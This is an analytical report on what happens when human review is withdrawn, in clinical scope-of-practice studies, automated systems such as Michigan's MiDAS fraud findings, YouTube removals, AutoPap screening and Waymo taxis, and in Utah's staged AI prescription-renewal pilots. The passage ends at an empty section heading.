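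The two studies may disagree because of differences in supervision, in the work, or in both. Most of Currie and Zhang's period came before the department granted full practice authority, and Chan and Chen note that the non-physicians would largely have worked under physicians' supervision or oversight. But Currie and Zhang describe the nurse practitioners as leading their own teams with full authority to diagnose and prescribe, so any oversight may have been light. The work also differed, since a primary care provider can see a patient again next month and correct a mistake, while an emergency clinician must decide within hours whether to send someone home. Neither study compares nurse practitioners in the same emergency departments before and after December 2016, which would separate the effect of supervision from that of the setting.

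### Laser treatment by optometrists

A long dispute about eye surgery concerns how to recognise a bad result. Optometrists examine eyes and treat some conditions, while ophthalmologists are physicians who specialise in eyes. Oklahoma is one of the few US states that let optometrists perform laser trabeculoplasty, a glaucoma treatment. The procedure lowers pressure inside the eye by directing a laser at the tissue through which fluid drains.

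*Comparison of outcomes of laser trabeculoplasty performed by optometrists vs ophthalmologists* (Stein et al., 2016) examined Medicare claims for 1,384 eyes treated in Oklahoma between 2008 and 2013. Of the 234 eyes that optometrists treated, 35.9% had at least one further session, compared with 15.1% of the 1,150 that ophthalmologists treated. After adjustment for other differences, the hazard of a repeat (the rate at which repeats occurred over time) was 189% higher for optometrists' patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from 100% to 317% higher, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

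It is much less certain whether patients were worse off. In a commentary published with the study, the optometrist Murray Fingeret objected that a second session does not necessarily mean the first one failed. Clinicians can treat half of the drainage tissue in one visit and plan to treat the other half later. Such plans would explain the whole gap if optometrists had planned two sessions for about a quarter of the eyes they treated, ophthalmologists had planned none, and both repeated treatment on the remaining eyes at the same rate of 15.1%. Insurance claims show that a session took place, but not the pressure in the eye or the reason for the repeat visit.

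Planned repeats still mean more visits and more cost, so the difference matters to whoever pays, but it is weak evidence that optometrists did the procedure badly. Schuman, Cantor and Heuer, writing for the American Academy of Ophthalmology, say the academy paid for the research. Its members compete with optometrists for this work. Stein and colleagues only urged lawmakers to be cautious until someone could explain the difference.

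*Comparative outcomes of selective laser trabeculoplasty delivered by optometrists compared with ophthalmologists* (Lee, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) had better measures but far fewer patients. It followed 207 eyes for up to two years at three British hospitals. Eye pressure, sharpness of vision and the number of glaucoma drops changed by similar amounts in both groups. More of the eyes treated by optometrists later had glaucoma surgery, but those treated by ophthalmologists needed more drops and were more likely to need further laser treatment or surgery in the first 18 months. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra drops may have helped some of the ophthalmologists' patients avoid surgery.

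With 84 eyes in one group and 123 in the other, the study could have missed a serious difference. If 15% of the eyes treated by ophthalmologists had needed further treatment, the optometrists' rate would have had to reach about 32% before a study of this size was likely to detect the difference. The British optometrists also worked in hospital eye departments. *Optometrist-delivered selective laser trabeculoplasty in the HES* (Konstantakopoulou, Varia and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a special training protocol at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Good results from hospital staff may not apply to an independent optometrist in Oklahoma.

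Supporters of wider laser privileges can cite much bigger numbers from OPLR, Utah's office for reviewing professional licences. Its *Legislative Inquiry Report Optometrist Laser Surgery Privileges* (2024) counted at least 195,000 laser procedures by optometrists in states that allow them, with one negative outcome on record. Serious harm may well be rare, but the rate is probably also low because so little gets reported. States set different thresholds for what optometrists must report, and ophthalmologists don't have to report at all, so OPLR could not compare the two professions.

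### Randomised trials

Randomised trials in which nurses replaced doctors, mostly in primary care, have generally found no significant difference in patients' health. Miranda Laurant and colleagues urged caution in a 2005 review, which Chan and Chen quote, because only one of the trials was large enough to establish that the two kinds of care were equivalent, many had flawed methods, and most followed patients for a year or less.

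Trials need very large numbers of patients to detect an uncommon harm. A trial would need about 34,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in preventable hospitalizations from 1.25% to 1.5%, the size of the gap in veterans' emergency departments. A trial with a few hundred patients can compare satisfaction or blood pressure, but not the risk of rare mistakes.

Kathleen Finn and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial at Massachusetts General Hospital that changed how closely senior doctors supervised trainee doctors, rather than who provided the care, as in the trials above. In one arrangement, the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patients, joined the trainees' daily rounds of patients already on the ward. In the other, the attending was available but did not join those rounds. Twenty-two attendings each worked under both arrangements,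 and the analysis covered 1,259 patients.

Doctors made 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision, compared with 107.6 under the usual arrangement. This 15% reduction was not statistically significant. Based on a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 11% increase. The rounds took just as long, but the most junior doctors spoke less when the attending was there, and fewer of them felt able to make decisions on their own.

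The trial was too small to confirm or exclude a 15% reduction in errors, which would be worth having, so it does not show that extra supervision achieves nothing, as is sometimes claimed. It also compared two levels of supervision, since trainees in both arrangements could call on the attending. The first half-hour of a supervisor's attention may prevent many more errors than the second, so the result provides little guidance about removing the supervisor altogether. Trainees are also still learning, and a supervisor who speaks for them may prevent an error now but leave them less prepared to avoid errors later.

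### Differences within a profession

In both large studies of veterans, individual clinicians differed far more than the professions did. Chan and Chen estimated each emergency department clinician's effect on the total cost of a case, again using who happened to be on duty. A physician one standard deviation costlier than the average physician added 21% to the cost, and the equivalent figure for nurse practitioners was 22%. The average gap between the professions was about 7%.

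If one nurse practitioner and one physician were picked at random, the nurse practitioner would be the less costly of the two 38% of the time, compared with 50% if the professions were equal. The figure falls to 28% if the average gap across all patients is twice the measured gap. The gap could be that large because the estimate covers only patients whom either profession might have treated, and those patients were healthier than average.

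This ranking mainly measures cost. Chan and Chen added up the costs of the emergency visit, any admission and any preventable hospital stay, with each stay priced at $19,220. They did not count deaths, and a clinician who cautiously admitted a borderline patient ranked lower even if the admission helped the patient. The 38% therefore does not mean that a nurse practitioner would be the safer choice in 38% of pairs.

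Currie and Zhang's scores are closer to a measure of safety, and they show even more variation among individual providers relative to the difference between professions. Patients of a provider one standard deviation better than average at preventing avoidable hospital stays were 44% less likely to have one and about 4% less likely to die within three years. The better providers also ordered fewer tests and made fewer referrals. The difference between physicians and the other providers was at most about a tenth of a standard deviation.

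This variation is another reason to distrust small trials. Some trials in Laurant's review compared fewer than ten nurse practitioners with fewer than ten physicians. If clinicians vary in cost as much as they did in the veterans' emergency departments, a trial with eight clinicians from each profession would typically be wrong by about 11% in either direction just because of which clinicians took part. Recruiting more patients would not reduce this error. Reliably detecting a 7% difference in cost would take roughly 150 clinicians from each profession.

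Because skill varies within each profession, a law that makes physicians supervise every nurse practitioner will assign some weak physicians to check strong nurse practitioners and leave the weakest physicians unsupervised. Employers in the emergency departments did not correct for this. Within each profession, Chan and Chen found almost no relationship between clinicians' productivity and either their pay or how sick their patients were. A hospital that measured individual results could assign supervision and its hardest cases much more precisely than a law based on job titles can.

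## Automated systems that ran without human reviewers

When physician supervision ends, a trained nurse practitioner still makes each decision. A few organisations have gone further and let software act without human review, including to accuse people of fraud and to drive taxis. These cases resemble the repeal of a human-review mandate more closely than any study of professions does. However, none of these organisations removed its reviewers while keeping everything else the same, so other changes could explain part of the results.

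### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraudulent unemployment claims. In many cases the software issued the fraud finding and imposed the penalty with no human involvement. In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl, a law professor who has represented people the system accused, writes that the state also laid off many of its staff. In August 2015 the agency stopped automating the findings and required trained staff to make every one.

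The agency then re-examined its old cases. It began with 22,427 fully automated findings and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The final figure was 85%, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), though many accounts give 93% as the system's error rate. If the final count includes the whole first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the automated findings it checked later. It also re-examined cases that the software had passed to an investigator.

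| Who made the original finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| Software alone, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Software, then an investigator, final count | 22,589 | 44% |

These figures cannot show how many errors the investigators caught. Suppose that 85 of every 100 cases they received were wrong, as in the automated group, and that they upheld all 15 sound ones. They must then have dismissed about 73 of the 85 wrong cases (86%) for 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong. But if the software mostly sent them stronger cases, of which only 44% were wrong to begin with, they could have upheld every case and caught no errors. The number of cases they dismissed would help settle this, but the agency counted only findings that ended in a penalty.

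The fully automated cases and those with staff involvement probably differed from the start, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. Cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The fully automated group may therefore have included more people who had moved house or stopped reading the agency's messages, and who had no chance to explain themselves.

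Staff also relied on a faulty rule. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread each total evenly over all the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in January and February, lost the job and claimed benefits in March. Averaging gives about $460 for each of the quarter's 13 weeks, so the person appears to have worked in March and hidden the income. This practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed, accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement, according to the unemployment agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). All other reasons together led to reversals in only about 13% of the cases re-examined. A reviewer who applies the same faulty rule as the software will not catch the errors that rule causes.

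The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to obtain, so it may have cleared some people who had cheated. The reversal rate therefore overstates how many of the accused were honest. It is still damning, because the state had imposed severe penalties without adequate evidence.

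The penalties were four times the disputed sum. Kohl explains that someone who had received $10,000 could owe $50,000 plus interest. The system also reopened claims going back to 2007 and sent notices to old addresses, so many people never learned of the accusation. If they did not appeal within 30 days, the finding became final and the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

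The agency counted 4,955 cases that went through appeals and 62,784 that did not, so people contested only about 7% of the findings. The agency eventually reversed about 44,000 of the uncontested findings, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The low number of appeals was therefore not a sign that the findings were accurate.

Michigan refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 claimants, some of whom had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. A state law signed in January 2017 bars fraud findings without human verification (Associated Press, 2017). At about the same time, the agency committed to sending findings by post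 as well as email and to delaying collection while an appeal is pending, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

In the year to September 2016, when staff were again making all the fraud findings, administrative law judges still reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. That figure is not comparable with the 85%, because the cases covered more than fraud and claimants often brought new facts to the hearing. There is also no similar audit of the findings that staff made before 2013. Michigan's record therefore shows how much harm an unchecked system can do, but not how much of it an ordinary reviewer would have prevented.

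### YouTube's removals in spring 2020

YouTube normally uses software to flag videos that may break its rules, and human reviewers decide whether they do. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it sent many reviewers home and let the software remove more videos without human review. In the second quarter of 2020, the first full quarter under this arrangement, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, which it described as more than double the previous quarter's total.

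Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and the number of videos that YouTube reinstated rose from 41,000 to 161,000. The share of appeals that succeeded doubled, from 25% to 50%. Because YouTube had also changed how readily it removed videos, this increase is not a direct measure of what the reviewers had been contributing.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains the choice between removing too many videos and leaving up too many that break the rules. In an ordinary quarter, reviewers find that millions of flagged videos break no rule. The software can flag too many videos because reviewers will correct its mistakes. Suppose it flags 100 videos, of which 60 break the rules. Careful reviewers would remove those 60 and keep the other 40. Without reviewers, the company could remove all 100, including 40 by mistake. Or it could remove only the 40 videos with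 the strongest flags. If 36 of those break the rules, the company would remove 4 videos by mistake and leave up 24 that break the rules.

YouTube chose to remove more videos at lower accuracy, particularly for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. It therefore accepted some of the additional mistakes in order to take down more harmful videos. With the same few reviewers and a stricter threshold for removal, it would have wrongly removed fewer videos and missed more violations.

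The company also tried to limit the damage by assigning extra staff to appeals and no longer issuing strikes, the formal warnings that can lead to the loss of a channel, for most videos that no person had reviewed. The change to strikes also makes the figures harder to interpret, because people who knew they had broken the rules now had less reason to appeal. That could have raised the success rate of appeals even if the software had been no less accurate.

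Reinstatements rose from about 0.7% to 1.4% of all removals. The share of wrongful removals was probably higher in both quarters, since uploaders appealed only about 3% of removals. Many of the rest may have been spam whose uploaders had no grounds for appeal, but other uploaders may have thought an appeal wasn't worth the trouble.

### Cervical smears that no person reads

Medicine has an older and much better tested example. In cervical screening, a technician examines cervical cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or changes that could lead to it. Most slides are normal, so the work is repetitive and technicians miss some abnormal ones. In September 1995 the FDA approved a machine called AutoPap to re-check slides that a person had already read. Its manufacturer, NeoPath, then asked for permission to let the machine clear some slides that no person had read.

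An FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and asked for new studies comparing the machine with ordinary practice, according to *In Brief* in The Gray Sheet, a trade newsletter on medical devices. In December 1997, the FDA still limited such machines to second readings, according to CDC's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*. NeoPath returned with data on about 31,500 slides, and in January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, The Gray Sheet reported.

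In the trial described in *The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (1998), laboratories first processed every slide in the usual way, with a technician reading all of them and a second reading of a random 10%. They then ran the same slides through AutoPap, which ranked them by how likely they were to be abnormal. The laboratories recorded the lowest-ranked quarter as normal and archived them. Technicians read the rest, this time with access to the ranking, and the highest-ranked slides got a second reading. Where the two methods disagreed, the researchers used a separate process to determine the correct result.

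The AutoPap method found more of the abnormal slides and raised fewer false alarms. The trial tested skipping the lowest quarter together with better-aimed second readings, so it does not prove that skipping was harmless on its own. Suppose 50 of 1,000 slides are abnormal. Under the old method, technicians miss 10 and the random second reading catches 1 of those, which leaves 9 missed. Under the new method, AutoPap wrongly clears 2 and technicians miss 10 of the remaining 48, but the targeted second reading catches 7 of those 10, which leaves 5 missed. The laboratory misses fewer abnormal slides overall, even though the machine adds errors of its own. It also needs fewer readings, about 90 for every 100 slides instead of 110.

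The FDA approved this use in May 1998 with limits. According to the approval record, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, the machine may clear up to 25% of the slides it processes successfully and must select at least 15% for a second human reading. Laboratories may not use it on slides they have classed as high-risk.

*The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* identifies a successor to the machine, which a British trial later tested alongside a rival system. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) studied samples from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester and randomly assigned about a third of them to ordinary manual reading. Staff read the other 48,271 twice, once manually and once with a microscope that took them to the areas the software had picked out. The more serious of the two results determined the woman's care.

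Assisted reading detected 8% fewer cases of serious precancerous change or cancer than manual reading (95% confidence interval 5% to 15% fewer). In most of the missed cases, the microscope had shown the reader the abnormal cells, but the reader failed to recognise them. Readers also found the assisted work more monotonous. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against assisted reading, although it let readers get through 60% to 80% more slides a day.

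Results were better for the slides that no person would need to read. The successor to AutoPap marked 22% of its slides as needing no further review, and these contained only 3.1% of the serious cases that the trial detected. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 22%. Overall, about 15 in every 1,000 women had a serious abnormality, so roughly 2 in every 1,000 cleared slides came from a woman with one.

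Because staff in the trial also read these slides, the 3.1% is close to a direct estimate of the harm that removing the reader would do. It leaves out women whose disease every reading missed, but a human reader would not have helped them either. Kitchener and colleagues judged the option very reliable and found that it saved money. They also calculated that manual reading would be better value for a health service willing to pay £2,500 per additional serious case detected, slightly less than the average cost of detecting one. A health service could therefore reasonably keep the reader.

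Newer software has improved on MAVARIC's result for assisted reading. In a multicentre randomised trial described in ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026), readers detected more abnormalities with the software than without it, and raised false alarms about as often. There is also more evidence on clearing slides automatically. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women, reported that cytologists agreed with more than 99% of the results that the AI called normal. Most of that agreement would be expected anyway, because so few smears are abnormal. In MAVARIC about 5.5% of samples were not negative, so readers would have agreed with about 94% of slides that a machine cleared at random.

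### Driverless taxis

Companies developing self-driving cars usually begin with a safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel and takes over if the software makes a mistake. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has removed safety drivers from much of its service. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The table compares their crashes per million miles with the company's estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

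| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because drivers are thought not to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a sober professional would be smaller.

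A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical and points out that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Some differences in the data make Waymo look worse, though, because it must report even minor contact that human drivers would rarely report to the police.

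The record is strong evidence that these taxis are safer than ordinary cars, but it does not measure what the safety drivers contributed. An ordinary motorist does all the driving, while a safety driver watches the software drive and occasionally steps in. A researcher would need to compare the same software on the same roads with and without a safety driver to measure the value of that oversight.

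If cars with a safety driver would have had 0.40 injury crashes per million miles instead of 0.67, removing the safety drivers led to about 73 more injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, even though both rates are far below the 3.77 for human drivers. Removing them could also have reduced crashes if safety drivers made enough wrong overrides. Waymo's published comparison is compatible with either possibility. Its earlier record with safety drivers would not show which is true, because the software has since improved and the service has spread to new streets.

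A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis may find it more useful to compare them with ordinary drivers than with cars that have safety drivers, because most passengers would otherwise travel in a car driven by a person. A company deciding when to remove its safety drivers needs to compare its cars with and without them.

### Why some removals went better than others

The four cases differ in almost every respect, so they cannot show how much any one safeguard matters. The clearest difference is in testing. AutoPap failed its first review and had to perform well on tens of thousands of slides before it could clear any without a human reader. Michigan's system made errors so often that checking just 20 of its automated findings would have exposed the problem, since, based on the final figures, about 17 of them would have been wrong.

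Such a test would have needed a better standard than the agency's own, because staff who averaged quarterly wages would have upheld many of the same findings. It would also need to be much larger where errors are rare. If 2 in every 1,000 cleared smears hide a serious abnormality, a check of 20 slides will find none of them 96% of the time. Withdrawing review in stages, as in Utah, is one way to collect enough cases.

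It also matters which decisions the software makes alone. AutoPap cleared the quarter of slides that were least likely to be abnormal and left the suspicious ones to people. Michigan did almost the reverse by automating fraud accusations, where a mistake could ruin someone. The agency could have let the software close cases that showed no sign of fraud and kept staff for the accusations. YouTube also automated some consequential decisions, but it reduced the harm from mistakes by withholding most strikes. Driverless taxis do not fit this pattern, since driving is dangerous and the software does all of it. Software can therefore be used safely beyond low-risk cases, but a company that does so needs far more evidence.

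Appeals can correct some of the errors that remain. YouTube told people what it had removed, made it easy to object and added staff to handle the objections. Michigan, by contrast, sent notices to old addresses and closed the case after 30 days. Appeals also direct human attention to where it is most useful. YouTube's staff had to review only about 3% of removals again, and half of those turned out to be mistakes.

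But people can appeal only if they know a decision has gone against them. A person whose video disappears will usually notice, but a woman whose abnormal smear the machine has cleared receives a normal result and has no reason to question it. The laboratory has to look for such errors itself. Kitchener and colleagues suggested that it could keep a rapid manual check of the cleared slides as quality control and still save staff time.

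## Utah's step-by-step removal of physician review from AI prescribing

Utah is removing human review from AI prescribing in stages so it can collect evidence before each step. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the first pilot. Its software renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines for $4 per renewal, and physicians will eventually stop approving each renewal if the software performs well enough. By the end of September 2026, the software had completed fewer than 600 requests, and physicians were probably still checking most renewals before they reached a pharmacy.

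### An agreement not to enforce the law

Utah promised not to enforce certain rules against the company, rather than licensing the software as the federal prescribing bill would let states do. The legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it negotiate "regulatory mitigation agreements", which relax a rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign each agreement.

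The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025, and Doctronic's service opened in January. While Doctronic follows the agreed safety protocol, the state's licensing division will not act against it for unlicensed practice when its software authorises a renewal. The division also will not discipline a physician who lets the software prescribe under their name without having direct contact with the patient. The state granted this waiver by contract, without an emergency, and the office can end it at any time.

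Patients can still sue, but it is unclear who would be liable. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, examined the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for errors that injure patients. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that courts had not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody had asked them to decide.

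Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office now forbids companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability.

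The office also states there that the licensing standards for the responsible physicians are unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement, which suspends discipline for physicians who act only as the named prescriber. The discrepancy matters because, as Svorny argued, losing a licence can be a heavier penalty than any damages a court can collect.

### Three stages of review

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must escalate to a physician when the information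 conflicts or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

In the first stage, a physician checks every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the third, physicians review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month, along with the cases the software escalates.

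The signed agreement set the first stage at 250 patients and the second at 1,000. With 192 drugs on the list, the first stage would have averaged little more than one patient per drug. The state has since made the test stricter. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the office must approve each advance. The state therefore can't release blood thinners from review because of a good record on blood-pressure pills.

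The third stage would catch some patterns of error but few individual mistakes. If the software made 10 dangerous mistakes in a month, a random 5% sample of that month's prescriptions would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about a 65% chance. The patient may already have taken the drug by the time a reviewer finds the mistake.

For most medicines, Doctronic is probably still in the first stage, where the state placed the whole pilot in April. If only renewals the software completed count towards the threshold of 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached it by the end of September. The agreement's first term ended in October, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as still running on 19 November, which suggests the state extended the agreement.

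### The medical board's objection and the missing records

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after the service opened. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who miss this reassessment may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the board's chair, later gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

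The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal. That was a good answer for the first stage but a weaker one for the later stages, when physicians would review renewals only after the software had issued them, and eventually only a random sample. Officials also said that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and they invited the board to examine the results. The board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the office.

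Part of the dispute is about which patient records the software can access. Surescripts may show that a patient collected a drug in March, but not that a blood test in April found kidney disease. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers requiring access to the patient's full health record. It acknowledges that these records matter most in treating chronic conditions, the kind of treatment Doctronic's patients need. But it recommends only that Doctronic ask for access or offer a free telehealth appointment, and record why any patient declines. A requirement could shut out people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate.

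The memo's best argument is that ordinary renewals are often handled no more carefully than AI renewals. Clinicians covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. But the office conceded that national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals are limited. A single emergency refill is also a weak precedent for repeated 90-day renewals.

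Its argument about the drug list is less convincing. Officials wrote that the list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but Nonalgorithmic points out that the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart-failure drug, which both need blood tests for safe use. The memo recommends checking laboratory results for patients taking certain blood thinners and one diuretic. It also recommends questions about bleeding before each blood-thinner refill and a physician visit after about 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from the list.

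### What the early figures show

Utah released its first detailed results in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. The table shows these results per 1,000 cases.

| Software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
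| Renew (720 cases) | 655 | 65, where the physician wanted more information |
| Escalate (280 cases) | 193 | 87, where the physician thought it overcautious |

The 65 cases matter most in deciding whether to remove the reviewer, because without a reviewer those prescriptions would have gone to a pharmacy. Not all of them are errors, since a physician who asks for a recent blood test may find it normal and approve the renewal. The 87 unnecessary escalations take time but are less dangerous. The office welcomed this caution in a new system.

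Later figures suggest that the software handles far fewer requests alone. Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the software completed fewer than 600 of them, or under 26%. According to Nonalgorithmic, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained these data and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October. The May figures, by contrast, imply that about 66% of cases ended in a renewal that the physician accepted. The two sets may count different things, since the 2,317 could include requests from people who failed the identity check, wanted a drug not on the list or gave up partway. The software may also have become more cautious.

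If physicians handle most requests, the software's record covers mainly the easier ones. Starting with easier requests is sensible, and AutoPap likewise cleared only the slides least likely to be abnormal. But Zach Boyd, who heads the policy office, has called the software overly cautious, and relaxing its escalation rules would give it harder cases that its early record does not cover.

Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. The state is checking these claims with 10 volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the software and there was a safety concern. That is slightly more than 2% if the reviewers examined all of the nearly 600 completed renewals, and a higher share if they examined fewer. About three months into the pilot, the state had reported no disagreement rated above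 "minor-to-moderate risk", but those ratings came from Doctronic's own analyses, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

### From refills to first prescriptions

Mello also warned of "scope creep". Once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah has widened its programme quickly, but through separate agreements, each with its own limits.

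Legion Health's pilot covers psychiatric medicines. Patients must be stable, already have a psychiatrist's treatment plan and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The software cannot renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the software's decisions to match physicians' judgment in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which physicians review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random checks follow.

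Doctronic's 91% rate of agreement with physicians in May would have failed Legion's first test, and so would the 97% it now reports. Doctronic's original agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no required rate. Legion would pass its first test with four disagreements in 250 cases, but its true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 4%.

In October 2026 the state added three pilots, covering refills, pelvic floor therapy and acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). August AI's software renews existing prescriptions, again with physician review first. Expect Fitness's software assesses patients and provides physical therapy exercises. Nolla Health's software can diagnose mild acne and choose a treatment, which makes it the state's first AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to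 issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

Utah's published rules reduce physician review of the acne prescriptions in stages, and news reports differ because they describe different stages. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every case, while Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, writes that the new pilots could eventually run without human review. At first, two Utah physicians must independently approve every prescription. If they agree with the software at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and it never misses a condition that should have stopped it, Nolla can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact. In the last stage, physicians need to check only 10% of cases each month, plus any that involve an adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

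Nolla's 95% threshold is lower than Legion's, although starting a treatment takes more judgement than continuing one. The lower stakes may justify this, since mistakes by Nolla's software should usually do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. The software can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

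### How much harm a clean record could hide

A record with no serious harm is reassuring only if it covers enough cases. If the true rate of serious harm is *h* per renewal, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *h* at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound for small rates is

*h* ≈ 3/*n*.

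After 250 renewals without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%. After 600, it could be as high as 0.5%, or 500 patients per 100,000 renewals. Nothing suggests that Doctronic's rate is that high, but 600 cases are too few to rule it out. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without serious harm.

The calculation also assumes that every injury is counted. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it learns of, but a patient with internal bleeding may go to hospital and never tell the company. A major change to the software would make earlier cases less informative, which adds a statistical reason for Mello's warning about scope creep.

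A clean record from the first stage shows only how the software performs with a physician checking it. If physicians stopped several dangerous renewals, the review that Utah plans to withdraw protected those patients. The second stage will be a better test, because patients can collect their medicine before a physician looks at the decision. It will still be incomplete, since the physician may cancel a bad renewal before it does any harm.

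### Agreement with physicians and the missing comparison

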